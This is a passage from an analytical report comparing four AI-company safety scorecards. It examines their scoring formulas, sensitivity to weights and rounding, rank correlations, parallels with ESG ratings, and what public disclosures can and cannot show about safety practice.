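| Foundation Model Transparency Index | D = Σs, where each s is 0 or 1 | T = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ |
| FLI AI Safety Index | D = Σg ÷ number of reviewers who graded the domain | T = (D₁ + … + D₆) ÷ 6 |
| SaferAI's ratings | D = Σ(w × s) | T = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄) ÷ 4 |
| AI Lab Watch | D = Σ(w × s) | T = (W₁ × D₁) + … + (W₇ × D₇) |

Stanford's total is a count of points, so grouping them into domains doesn't affect the result. AI Lab Watch relies most on weights, applying them to both its domains and the criteria within them. For Anthropic, risk assessment contributes 0.27 × 44 = 11.88 points and safety research contributes 0.14 × 68 = 9.52. The other five domains add 6.07, for a total of 27.47, which rounds to the published 27%.

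When a company can reach the same goal in two ways, Stelling and colleagues sometimes make an exception to SaferAI's formula and use the better of the two scores. Suppose a framework scores 10% for testing by the company's own staff and 75% for testing by outsiders. Under this exception, the company gets 75% rather than the average of 42.5%.

The Future of Life Institute doesn't score individual indicators. It averages in two steps, so each domain makes up a sixth of the total, however many reviewers or indicators it has. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each one on existential safety would make up 4.2% of the total and each one on information sharing 1.7%. Reviewers can weight indicators unequally, but they can't change a domain's share of the total.

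### Counting points

On the Stanford index, a company gets one point each for disclosing how much clean water its final training run used and for disclosing its risk thresholds. Only IBM and Writer disclosed their water use. Someone worried about dangerous models would hardly consider the two disclosures equally important, though people who live near a data center might care more about the water.

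Because each indicator is worth one point, the team doesn't have to defend a long list of weights, and readers can check a total by counting. But a subject still gets more weight if it has more indicators. Training data has 20 across three topics, twice as many as risks and mitigations. Some indicators also depend on each other. The three on data processing cover the methods a developer uses, the purpose of each method and how the developer carries it out. A developer that keeps its methods secret can hardly disclose the other two, so it can lose three points for one decision.

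Redesigning the questions therefore changes the weights. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues merged the separate topics on risks, limitations and trustworthiness into one topic with five indicators. They also split a question about data sources into separate questions about languages and subject areas.

Stanford CRFM publishes the score of one or zero for each indicator, so readers can recalculate the totals using only the indicators they care about. The table compares the published totals with totals for just the ten indicators on risks and mitigations.

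| Company | Total out of 100 | Rank | Risks and mitigations, out of 10 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 4 | 7 | 2= |
| Google | 41 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Amazon | 39 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 7 | 2= |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Meta | 31 | 9 | 1 | 9= |
| Alibaba | 26 | 10 | 0 | 11= |
| Mistral | 18 | 11 | 1 | 9= |
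| Midjourney | 14 | 12= | 0 | 11= |
| xAI | 14 | 12= | 0 | 11= |

IBM stays first, but OpenAI rises from seventh to joint second and Writer falls from second to sixth. Ten yes-or-no questions are a coarse measure, though. Between AI21 Labs and DeepSeek, each company is one point behind the one above it, so a single disputed answer could change the order. The ten questions also leave out risk thresholds, which the Stanford team lists under the model's release. The recount is good evidence that the ranking depends on which questions are chosen, but the new ranking isn't necessarily better.

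A smaller change to the scoring has much less effect. Wan and colleagues also report each company's average across fifteen of the larger topics, so that a topic with four questions counts as much as one with twelve. Amazon then moves slightly ahead of Google, and Meta slightly ahead of DeepSeek, but the top four stay in the same order.

### Changing the weight of a domain

SaferAI's top two companies are only a point apart. Some readers might leave out risk governance because they doubt that a committee described in a policy has much influence. Others might count it twice because companies can improve their governance without waiting for new science. The table shows how each change affects the top seven companies.

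| Company | Published total | Without governance | Governance counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29.3% | 37.2% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| G42 | 24% | 19.7% | 27.0% |
| Meta | 21% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23.3% | 18.4% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16.7% | 18.8% |

For example, Anthropic scores 26%, 21% and 41% in the three domains other than governance, an average of 29.3%. OpenAI scores 32%, 28% and 38%, an average of 32.7%, so it would lead if governance were left out. If those three domains share the remaining weight equally, Anthropic stays ahead only when governance makes up more than about 19% of the total. Governance currently makes up 25%.

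Without governance, Meta and Google DeepMind tie at 23.3%, and G42 falls from third to fifth. Google DeepMind would pass Meta if risk treatment, where it scores higher, made up more than about 34% of the total. If governance counted twice, Google DeepMind would drop behind Microsoft and Amazon. SaferAI publishes the domain scores as whole percentages, so any of these averages could be off by up to half a point. Rounding could therefore be hiding a gap between Meta and Google DeepMind or changing the order of the companies just below them, but OpenAI's lead of 3.3 points without governance is too large for rounding to explain.

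Anthropic's first place depends much less on the weights in the other two scorecards that rank it first. If AI Lab Watch had weighted its seven domains equally, Anthropic would have scored 25.6%, Google DeepMind 20.1% and OpenAI 15.4%, close to the published 27%, 21% and 17%. Google DeepMind's biggest lead over Anthropic was in planning, where it scored 26% to Anthropic's 14%, but planning would have to make up about 39% of the total, instead of 6%, to put Google DeepMind first. The criticism that Stein-Perlman's weights were guesswork is fair, but other reasonable guesses would have produced the same top three.

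The Future of Life Institute publishes only letter grades for its domains, so nobody can recalculate its totals exactly. But the grades do limit how much a different weighting could change the results. OpenAI outscored Anthropic only in risk assessment, and by less than 0.4 points, since both got a C+ there. For OpenAI to come first overall, risk assessment would have to make up more than half of the total.

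### Turning letters into numbers and back

The Future of Life Institute averages letter grades by converting them to the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0. A plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3, up to 4.3 for an A+.

The step from one full letter to the next is therefore worth one point anywhere on the scale. A company that gets a B in one domain and an F in another has the same average, 1.5, as a company with a C and a D. This makes sense only if going from an F to a D is as much of an improvement as going from a C to a B. But an F in risk assessment means there is no credible assessment, and going from no testing to some may be a much bigger improvement than going from partial to good testing. The letters put companies in order, but the institute's descriptions of the grades don't show that the steps are equal.

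The institute then converts the average back into a letter grade, and it appears to round down. All 17 overall grades in the last two editions fit this rule. A C+ requires at least 2.3, for example, so OpenAI's 2.28 in July 2026 earned it a C.

OpenAI's grade in the Future of Life Institute's index fell from the C+ it had in December 2025, and the results table marks the change with a downward arrow. But its score fell by only 0.03, from 2.31. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, and it kept its C. The institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer between the editions, so a change of 0.03 is very weak evidence that OpenAI became less careful.

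One reviewer could have made the difference. If all seven had graded a domain and one had raised OpenAI's grade there by a full letter, the company's total would have risen by 1 ÷ 42, or about 0.024. With fewer reviewers in the domain, the increase would have been larger.

The same letter grade can also cover quite different scores. Axios correctly reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, but OpenAI's score was just below the top of the C range and Google DeepMind's was just above the bottom. Their scores differed by 0.27, nine times the change that lowered OpenAI's grade from C+ to C.

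If the institute rounded to the nearest letter instead of rounding down, six of the nine companies would move up a grade. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D. xAI and DeepSeek would each get a D- instead of an F, and only Mistral would fail. The institute's finding that one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed therefore depends on how it rounds. Rounding down is a normal way to apply a pass mark, but a reader who sees only the letters can't tell how close a company came to the next grade.

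The domain letters lose information in the same way. Z.ai ranks just above Alibaba, 0.88 to 0.87, although its letter is worse in governance and no better in any other domain. Mistral got five Fs and a D-, and its total is 0.33. If every F stood for an average of exactly zero, the total would be below 0.17, so some reviewers must have given Mistral better than an F in domains where its overall grade was an F.

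### When a good domain makes up for a bad one

All four formulas let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. On the FLI index, a company with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would average 3.33, a B+. That company could have excellent tests, policies and whistleblower protections but no credible plan for keeping control of the systems it is trying to build.

Letting high scores in some areas offset low scores in others is fairly harmless when a scorecard measures disclosure. Information about water use can't replace information about risk thresholds, but it is still useful to someone. Offsetting is a bigger problem when a scorecard measures safety practices, because these often depend on each other. Good tests do little to reduce risk if the company's leaders can ignore the results, and filters that stop users from misusing a model don't help once someone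 has stolen the model and removed the filters.

A scorecard could deal with this by setting a minimum for each domain. The strictest version would limit a company's overall grade to its lowest domain grade. On the July 2026 FLI index, Anthropic and OpenAI would then tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would fail. Requiring companies to pass every domain, but otherwise leaving the averages unchanged, would fail the same six, adding Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to the three that already failed.

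If SaferAI's ratings required at least 25% in each domain, only OpenAI would pass. Anthropic has the highest total, but it would fail because it scored 21% for risk analysis and evaluation. If companies were ranked by their lowest domain score instead of their total, xAI would fall the furthest. It is eighth by total, partly because it scored 22% for risk identification, but its 5% for risk treatment would tie it with Cohere for last place.

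On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind's lowest domain score was 4%, Anthropic's was 3%, and every other company scored zero in at least one domain. All seven would have failed if the scorecard had required at least 5% in every domain. If the Stanford index required at least a tenth of the points in each domain, five companies would fail, including Anthropic, which came fourth but earned at most three of the 34 upstream points.

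These results show the main drawback of minimums at current standards. If nearly every company fails, the scorecard no longer distinguishes those that have done some of the work from those that have done none. A minimum also gives the domain with the worst evidence a lot of influence over the result. Stein-Perlman gave less weight to things outsiders could barely see, but a minimum for security could fail a company for keeping its preparations secret.

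A softer option is the geometric mean. For SaferAI's four domains, this means multiplying the scores and taking the fourth root, so a very low score lowers the result more than in an ordinary average. OpenAI would get 33.0% and Anthropic 32.4%, a gap too small to rank them given the rounding. xAI would drop from 16% to 13.9%. A zero in any domain still makes the total zero, so this method would not suit AI Lab Watch.

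The simplest improvement would be to keep the average and always print the lowest domain score beside it. Readers could then see that Anthropic's C+ comes with a D+ for existential safety, without anyone having to decide how much the D+ should count.

### What a total means

Anthropic has 34% from SaferAI, 46 out of 100 from Stanford and a C+ from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Putting these on one scale can be misleading. The C+ stands for 2.66 out of 4.3, or 62%, so Anthropic would appear to do nearly twice as well on the FLI index as on SaferAI's ratings.

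The percentages aren't comparable, because 100% means something different on each scorecard. A full score on Stanford's index requires answers to questions that companies can mostly answer today. A full score from SaferAI requires an exemplary commitment on each of 65 practices, many of them borrowed from much older industries.

Companies have collectively come much closer to meeting Stanford's standard than SaferAI's. SaferAI's peer ceiling, which combines the best score on each indicator, is 51%. The same calculation for the Stanford index gives at least 97 points, because IBM earned 95, and Writer and Anthropic earned two of the points IBM missed. Anthropic's 34% on SaferAI's ratings is two-thirds of the combined best, while its 46 points on Stanford's index are less than half.

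No formula could convert one score into another either, because the scorecards measure different things and can rank the same companies in opposite orders. Amazon scores higher than Meta on the Stanford index (39 points to 31) but lower on SaferAI's ratings (18% to 21%).

None of the totals is a probability that a company is safe. A probability needs a defined event, a period of time and a way to estimate how likely the event is. One example is the chance that a company's models cause more than a thousand deaths within a year. SaferAI asks companies to state their risk tolerance in roughly this form, but its own percentages measure how fully a document covers a list of practices, so Cohere's score of 8% does not mean that SaferAI puts the chance of disaster at 92%.

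For the same reason, a company that doubles its score has not necessarily halved its risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that bringing the typical company up to the peer ceiling could make AI substantially safer, but they say this assumes that better frameworks are associated with lower risk. That seems likely, though their scores don't measure how strong the association is.

The danger a company poses also depends on what its models can do, which SaferAI's ratings of written policies do not measure. A small developer with weak models and a thin policy could pose less risk than the top-ranked company.

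## How far the rankings agree

In 2025, all four scorecards covered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI and ranked Anthropic first among the five. They differed on whether Google or OpenAI came second and on where Meta ranked.

### The rankings side by side

The table shows the nine companies that appeared on at least two scorecards, with each company's place in the full list in brackets. It uses the December 2025 edition of the FLI index because it is closest in time to the other three scorecards. Stanford scores Google as a whole, while the others score Google DeepMind.

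| Company | Stanford, December 2025 | FLI, December 2025 | SaferAI, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 (4) | 2.67 (1) | 34% (1) | 27% (1) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 41 (5) | 2.08 (3) | 20% (5) | 21% (2) |
| OpenAI | 35 (7) | 2.31 (2) | 33% (2) | 17% (3) |
| Meta | 31 (9) | 1.10 (6) | 21% (4) | 5% (4) |
| xAI | 14 (12=) | 1.17 (4) | 16% (8=) | 3% (5=) |
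| DeepSeek | 32 (8) | 1.02 (7) | – | 1% (7) |
| Alibaba | 26 (10) | 0.98 (8) | – | – |
| Amazon | 39 (6) | – | 18% (6=) | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | 18% (6=) | 3% (5=) |

Another eleven companies appeared on only one scorecard. Only Stanford scored IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Mistral and Midjourney. Only SaferAI scored G42, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere, and only the Future of Life Institute graded Z.ai.

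Five companies appear on all four scorecards. The scorecards agree on which company is ahead in seven of the ten possible pairs and disagree in three. Stanford and AI Lab Watch put Google ahead of OpenAI, while SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute put OpenAI ahead. Only SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google, by one percentage point, and only the Future of Life Institute put xAI ahead of Meta, by 0.07 points. The institute's July 2026 edition agrees with the other scorecards on this last pair, putting Meta well ahead of xAI.

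xAI made the biggest jump between two lists. Among the seven companies that both Stanford and the Future of Life Institute scored, it came last on Stanford's index and fourth on the institute's. Meta ranged from third of the common five on SaferAI's ratings to last on the FLI index, and Google ranged from second to fourth.

xAI's lead over Meta on the FLI index came from a single domain. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a C for information sharing and Meta a D-. Without that domain, Meta would have been ahead. xAI had answered the institute's survey, which counts toward that domain, and Meta had not.

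The three companies that rank highest for transparency on Stanford's index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, don't appear on any of the other scorecards, so comparisons with the index leave them out.

### Measuring the agreement

A rank correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that says how similarly two lists order the same companies. It is 1 if the order is identical, -1 if one list is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the two orders have nothing to do with each other. The most common version is Spearman's coefficient, usually written ρ (rho):

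ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies on both lists, and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. Companies on only one list must be removed before the rest are ranked again from 1 to n. Because the differences are squared, one company moving three places counts for more than three companies moving one place each.

Stanford and the Future of Life Institute have seven companies in common.

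| Company | Stanford rank | FLI rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | -1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 6 | -2 | 4 |
| Meta | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 7 | -1 | 1 |
| xAI | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

The squared rank differences add up to 16. With seven companies, n(n² − 1) is 7 × 48 = 336, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − (6 × 16) ÷ 336, or about 0.71. xAI accounts for 9 of the 16.

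The next table gives the correlation for each of the six pairs of scorecards. Because each pair has different companies in common, the table also gives the correlation for only the five companies that appear on all four scorecards. The last column uses all the companies a pair shares and shows how often a random shuffle of one ranking would match the other at least as well as the real ranking does.

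| Pair | Companies in common | ρ | ρ for the common five | Random orders that match as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and FLI | 7 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 4% |
| Stanford and SaferAI | 6 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 15% |
| Stanford and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 3% |
| FLI and SaferAI | 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 12% |
| FLI and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 2% |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 4% |

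xAI and Microsoft tie on AI Lab Watch, so each gets a rank of 5.5 in the comparison with SaferAI. The short formula is only approximate when there are ties, but the exact calculation also gives 0.81.

All six correlations between pairs of scorecards are positive, and most are fairly high. Stanford's index and AI Lab Watch match perfectly, both ranking the five companies compared in the order Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. This is surprising because Stanford's index measures disclosure, while AI Lab Watch concentrates on extreme risks.

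The correlation with SaferAI rises from 0.70 to 0.90 when the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition replaces the December one. The correlation with Stanford rises to 0.79 (now for eight companies, including Mistral), and the correlation with AI Lab Watch rises to 0.94. These comparisons are less fair because they compare mid-2026 grades with 2025 scores.

### What so few companies can show

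The coefficient rose from 0.70 to 0.90 only because Meta and xAI swapped fourth and fifth place among the five companies. The two had been 0.07 points apart in December. Since a swap that small can move the coefficient by 0.20, there is little point in arguing over whether SaferAI agrees more closely with Stanford or with the Future of Life Institute.

Leaving out one company can change the result just as much. The correlation between the Stanford and Future of Life Institute scorecards is 0.71, but it rises to 0.89 without xAI and falls to 0.54 without Anthropic.

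Five companies can appear in 120 different orders, and 14 of those would give a correlation of at least 0.70 with any fixed list, so the agreement between SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute could fairly easily be luck. For four of the six pairs of scorecards, a random order would agree as closely less than 5% of the time. But the six results aren't independent, because each scorecard appears in three of them and the same few companies appear in all.

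Rankings can also easily agree more than chance would predict. Anyone who follows the industry would expect Anthropic to score higher than DeepSeek on safety, and the correlations mostly reflect wide gaps like that one. The scorecards are much less help in comparing companies that are close together, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind often are.

The choice of companies could matter even more. If the Future of Life Institute had also graded IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs and put them at the top in Stanford's order, the correlation between the two scorecards would have been 0.90. Putting them at the bottom in the same order would have made it -0.37. The published correlation of 0.71 is therefore some evidence about large, well-known developers, but it doesn't show whether transparent companies in general are also careful.

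### Meta and Google DeepMind

Stelling and colleagues say their order for Meta and Google DeepMind is unusual because they focused narrowly on written commitments, while the other assessments also considered factors like safety research and model cards. They say the assessments complement rather than contradict each other.

They point to two strengths in Meta's framework. One is risk modeling, or working out step by step how a model could lead to a disaster. Meta scored 41% on this, the highest of the twelve companies. Meta says it maps "the potential causal pathways" to each catastrophic outcome, and it publishes a scenario for each, along with the abilities a model would need to bring it about. One such outcome is an attack, automated from start to finish, that takes over a well-protected company's network. The other strength is Meta's more detailed commitments on monitoring models after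 release.

Google DeepMind lost marks for its more discretionary wording, but Stelling and colleagues found that its framework is the only one that covers all four of the main areas they suggest: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI that does AI research.

Meta leads by one point in risk identification, six in risk analysis and four in governance, but trails by seven in risk treatment. Its average across the four domains is therefore only one point higher.

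AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind 16 points ahead of Meta. Almost half of that gap came from risk assessment, where they scored 29% and 1%, and another quarter came from safety research, where they scored 56% and 28%. Both domains cover work the companies had done and published. SaferAI scores neither domain, and a company can write fairly clear promises but publish few tests, so the two results are compatible, as Stelling and colleagues say.

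Their explanation works less well for the FLI index, whose safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's own indicators. The two groups answered the same questions about the same kind of document but reached different conclusions. In December 2025, FLI's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ in that domain, level with Anthropic and OpenAI, and gave Meta a D+. SaferAI scored Google DeepMind 13 points below OpenAI and slightly below Meta.

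The Future of Life Institute's comments suggest one reason it and SaferAI rate Meta differently. The institute called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive and praised it as the only one with thresholds based on outcomes, but said that Meta had set its threshold for acting too high and that it was unclear who would decide. SaferAI doesn't judge whether a threshold is low enough, so it would give a good rating to a clear but lenient threshold that another reviewer might mark down as dangerous.

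By July 2026, after both companies had revised their frameworks, the gap on the FLI index had narrowed, with Google DeepMind at a C and Meta at a C-. The evidence that Google DeepMind does more on safety than Meta is fairly good, since three scorecards agree and two of them show a wide gap. SaferAI's one-point difference is too small to count as evidence against this conclusion.

### Scope, measurement and weights

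Investors have had the same problem with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which score how companies treat the environment, their workers and their shareholders. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six ESG rating agencies and found that the correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories to separate three causes of disagreement. Scope is what a rating covers. One agency might consider a company's lobbying while another ignores it. Measurement is how agencies assess something they both cover. One might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Weights are how much each category counts in the total. In their analysis, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement,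 scope for 38% and weights for only 6%.

The six correlations between the AI scorecards average 0.75, which is higher than the figure in the ESG study. This isn't good evidence that the AI scorecards are more reliable, because the companies they cover are easier to rank. The ESG study covered hundreds of companies, including many that were hard to tell apart, while the AI scorecards compare four or five leading developers with a few that publish very little.

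Nobody seems to have broken down the disagreement between the AI scorecards by cause in the same way, and it would be difficult. The Future of Life Institute doesn't publish scores for individual indicators, and five companies are far too few to estimate how much each cause contributes. But the published scores allow some rough tests.

The scorecards differ in scope, even when they measure transparency. AI Lab Watch gave xAI 28% for sharing information about risks and Google DeepMind 13%, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave xAI 14 points and Google 41. AI Lab Watch's category covered incidents, risks and dangerous capabilities. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also covers training data, computing power, users and terms of use, so a company that talks openly about risk but says little about how it builds its models can do well on one scorecard and badly on the other.

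If differences in scope were the main cause of the disagreement, the rankings should agree more when the scorecards cover more similar subjects. Ranking companies only on Stanford's ten indicators for risks and mitigations raises the correlation with SaferAI from 0.54 to 0.75 and the correlation with the December FLI index from 0.71 to 0.80. But it lowers the correlation with AI Lab Watch from 0.83 to 0.72, mainly because OpenAI moves above Google. The test therefore provides some, but inconsistent, evidence that scope is a cause.

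The safety frameworks domain of the FLI index has nearly the same scope as SaferAI's ratings, so the two should agree closely if differences in measurement don't matter. In December 2025, their correlation for the five companies common to the scorecards was 0.58, lower than the 0.70 for the two scorecards' overall rankings. Tied letter grades explain part of this, since three companies got a C+ and two got a D+. But ties don't explain why FLI's reviewers put Google DeepMind clearly ahead of Meta. The correlation rises to 0.90 with the July 2026 grades, although by then the reviewers were reading newer frameworks than the ones in SaferAI's paper.

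Weights seem to matter least, as in the ESG study. Reweighting can change the order of nearly level companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI on SaferAI's ratings. But no weights could put Meta (5%) ahead of Google DeepMind (21%) on AI Lab Watch, because Google DeepMind scored at least as high in all seven domains. The same is true of the December FLI index, where Google DeepMind had a better grade than Meta in all six domains.

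The AI scorecards also assessed the companies at different times, a difference that doesn't fit neatly into any of the three causes. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all newer than the models Stanford scored in its own December edition. AI Lab Watch's scores were from July, before GPT-5 came out. AI companies release new models every few months, so some of the disagreement may come from changes in the companies rather than from differences of opinion about them.

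When scorecards differ because they cover different subjects, readers can choose the one that covers the subject they care about. Someone who wants to know whether a company will explain its training data, for example, can use Stanford's index alone. Disagreements over measurement are harder to resolve, because readers have to go back to the evidence and decide which assessment fits it better.

### Why agreement is not independent confirmation

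Agreement among the four scorecards is much weaker evidence than agreement among separate assessments would be, because the scorecards rely on much of the same information and some borrow criteria from others.

Of the four projects, the Future of Life Institute's index uses the most material from the others. The institute says SaferAI supplied its indicators and the evidence behind its own assessment for the July 2026 edition, though the institute's reviewers still decided the grades. For the indicator on safety research, the institute started from AI Lab Watch's record of what companies had published and added newer papers and missing companies. If the reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, about a fifth of the total would be based partly on material from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch.

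The scorecards are also linked in smaller ways. Two of the FLI index's benchmarks come from the same Stanford center that produces the transparency index, though they test how models behave rather than what companies disclose. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for a change in xAI's framework. The draft had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking when it came out in July 2025. The final version, published the following month, no longer included them.

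The Future of Life Institute borrowed indicators from SaferAI, but that doesn't seem to be why their rankings agree. Without its safety frameworks domain, the December FLI index would almost certainly rank the five shared companies in the same order, so its correlation with SaferAI's ratings would still be 0.70. The borrowing probably does mean that both projects now share SaferAI's view of what a good framework contains, so if SaferAI left out something important, the institute's reviewers may not have thought to look for it.

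All four projects rely heavily on what the companies write about themselves. The same system card can earn a company points for disclosure on Stanford's index, a better grade for risk assessment from the Future of Life Institute and a higher score on AI Lab Watch. A company's safety framework can likewise count toward its ratings from SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and Stanford, whose index has an indicator for risk thresholds. If a company's report on its tests is misleading, several scorecards can contain the same error and appear to confirm each other.

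This matters most for Anthropic's first place, the result on which all four scorecards agree. Anthropic may well be the most careful of the five companies, but a company that simply wrote longer and clearer documents than its competitors would also tend to come first on all four.

A better check would use evidence that the companies didn't write. The closest any scorecard comes to this is the current harms domain of the FLI index, where four of the seven indicators in December 2025 were benchmark results. The grades in that domain were C+ for Anthropic, C for Google DeepMind, C- for OpenAI, D+ for Meta and F for xAI. The five companies are in the same order on Stanford's index and AI Lab Watch.

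The match is mildly encouraging, but it covers one domain out of six, and the other indicators in that domain, such as those on privacy and watermarks, still depend partly on company documents. The reviewers also knew which company they were grading. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that an ESG agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in individual categories. The same could happen to an expert who grades Anthropic's benchmark results just after reading its safety policy.

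## What public information can show about safety practice

All four scorecards rely on company documents, so readers who use them to judge what companies do must assume that the companies keep their promises and publish their good work. Either assumption can be wrong. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to treat official company reports as truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the high stakes.

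### Two ways for a score to be wrong

A scorecard will underrate a company that is careful but publishes little, and overrate one that makes promises it doesn't keep. The table shows both errors and the two cases where the public record gives the right impression. Companies A, B and C are hypothetical.

| | The company does it | The company doesn't do it |
|---|---|---|
| The company promises or describes a practice | Company A promises to test every model before release, and does. Its score is about right. | xAI promised to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a system card. A score for the promise is too high. |
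| The company publishes nothing about it | Company B tests every model thoroughly but never mentions it. Its score is too low. | Company C doesn't test its models or claim to. Its low score is about right. |

xAI had made its promise twice. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it agreed to disclose its models' capabilities and to be open about its risk assessments, and its own framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported in mid-July that the company had published no system card for Grok 4 and had not answered questions about whether one existed. Google and OpenAI had also been late with system cards that year.

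xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, about six weeks after the release. The company was therefore late rather than permanently silent, but people had been using the model for weeks without the card. SaferAI's 16% for xAI would be the same if the card had come out on release day or never, because SaferAI scores only the promise.

The same release may also illustrate the opposite error. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. If he was right, AI Lab Watch's score of 1% for xAI's risk assessment, dated 13 July 2025, may have understated the work xAI had done. Outsiders could not check his claim. Nolan quotes Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, who wondered which tests xAI had run and "whether they were done properly".

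Even a published model card may show little about a company's safety practice. The card for Grok 4 opens with xAI's commitment to reducing risks. In the card for Grok 4.5, released in 2026, xAI says the card's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful. Both cards would count equally under a yes-or-no question about whether a company publishes model cards. xAI (2025) also writes in the December version of its safety framework that the framework complies with California's transparency law, but this is the company's own claim, not an independent finding.

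Stelling and colleagues defend giving low scores to companies that may be doing good work in private. They chose practices that they think companies should document publicly, so they think a low score probably means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. They accept that detailed promises could expose a company to legal liability, but they see this as part of being accountable. Their argument is a fair reason to mark down a document, but the low score doesn't show whether the company behind it is careless.

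### Why silence is hard to interpret

A company that publishes nothing about a safety practice may lack it. Or the company may have the practice but keep it secret, to protect itself from competitors or lawsuits, or because a description would help attackers.

Stanford's index offers some evidence that companies often have relevant information they haven't published. For the 2024 edition, the team for the first time asked companies to write their own transparency reports. Wan and colleagues say the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some disclosed how much computation they had used in training. Others said they had used no human labor to create training data, which partly explained why they had disclosed nothing about their workers.

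Companies can also stop disclosing things they have measured before. In the 2024 edition, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions from training its model. It did not disclose them in 2025, though it probably still knew how to estimate them.

How much silence reveals depends on how often companies with a practice publish it. Let p be the share of companies that have the practice, and d the share of those that disclose it. If no company falsely claims to have the practice, the chance that a silent company has it is:

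p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Suppose 60% of companies have a particular safety practice. If 90% of the companies that have it disclose it, a company that says nothing has only a 13% chance of having it, so silence suggests that it lacks the practice. If only 20% disclose it, the chance is 55%, barely below the initial 60%.

Nobody knows the values of p and d for most safety practices. But d is presumably high for anything that helps sell a model, such as good test results, and low for security. Giving a company zero when it discloses nothing is therefore more reasonable for some indicators than for others, even within one scorecard.

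### Promises to protect model weights

The limits of public information matter most for security, because a thief with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies invest in protecting weights because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is reasonable to grade, but it doesn't show how well the weights are protected. A company could test very carefully whether its model can hack computers and still have poor security itself.

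The most detailed check of companies' safety promises covers the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. A company got a point for an indicator if the team found enough evidence, in material the company had published by 31 December 2024, that it had done what the indicator describes. They didn't use press reports, leaks or outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

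The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which had three indicators: keeping the weights in a secure environment, running a program to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Most companies scored zero on all three because they had published too little to earn a point. The average for this area was 17%, with eleven zeros, but the paper's detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23% and reduce the zeros to ten.

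Wang and colleagues don't conclude that these companies left their weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept its other promises in private. It also may not have been free to disclose some things, such as information it had shared with a government. The White House asked for the same protection from companies that develop few models of their own, so some of the zeros may not mean much. The 53% is the share of indicators for which outsiders found evidence, and the share of promises kept could be higher.

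A company's safety practice could also be worse than its score suggests, because the researchers gave points for constructive steps even when the company's other conduct worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies without audio or image models automatically got the points for watermarking such content. But the researchers didn't accept every claim companies made about themselves. Salesforce cited its program for rewarding people who report flaws, but got no point because it didn't specify that the program covered its AI systems.

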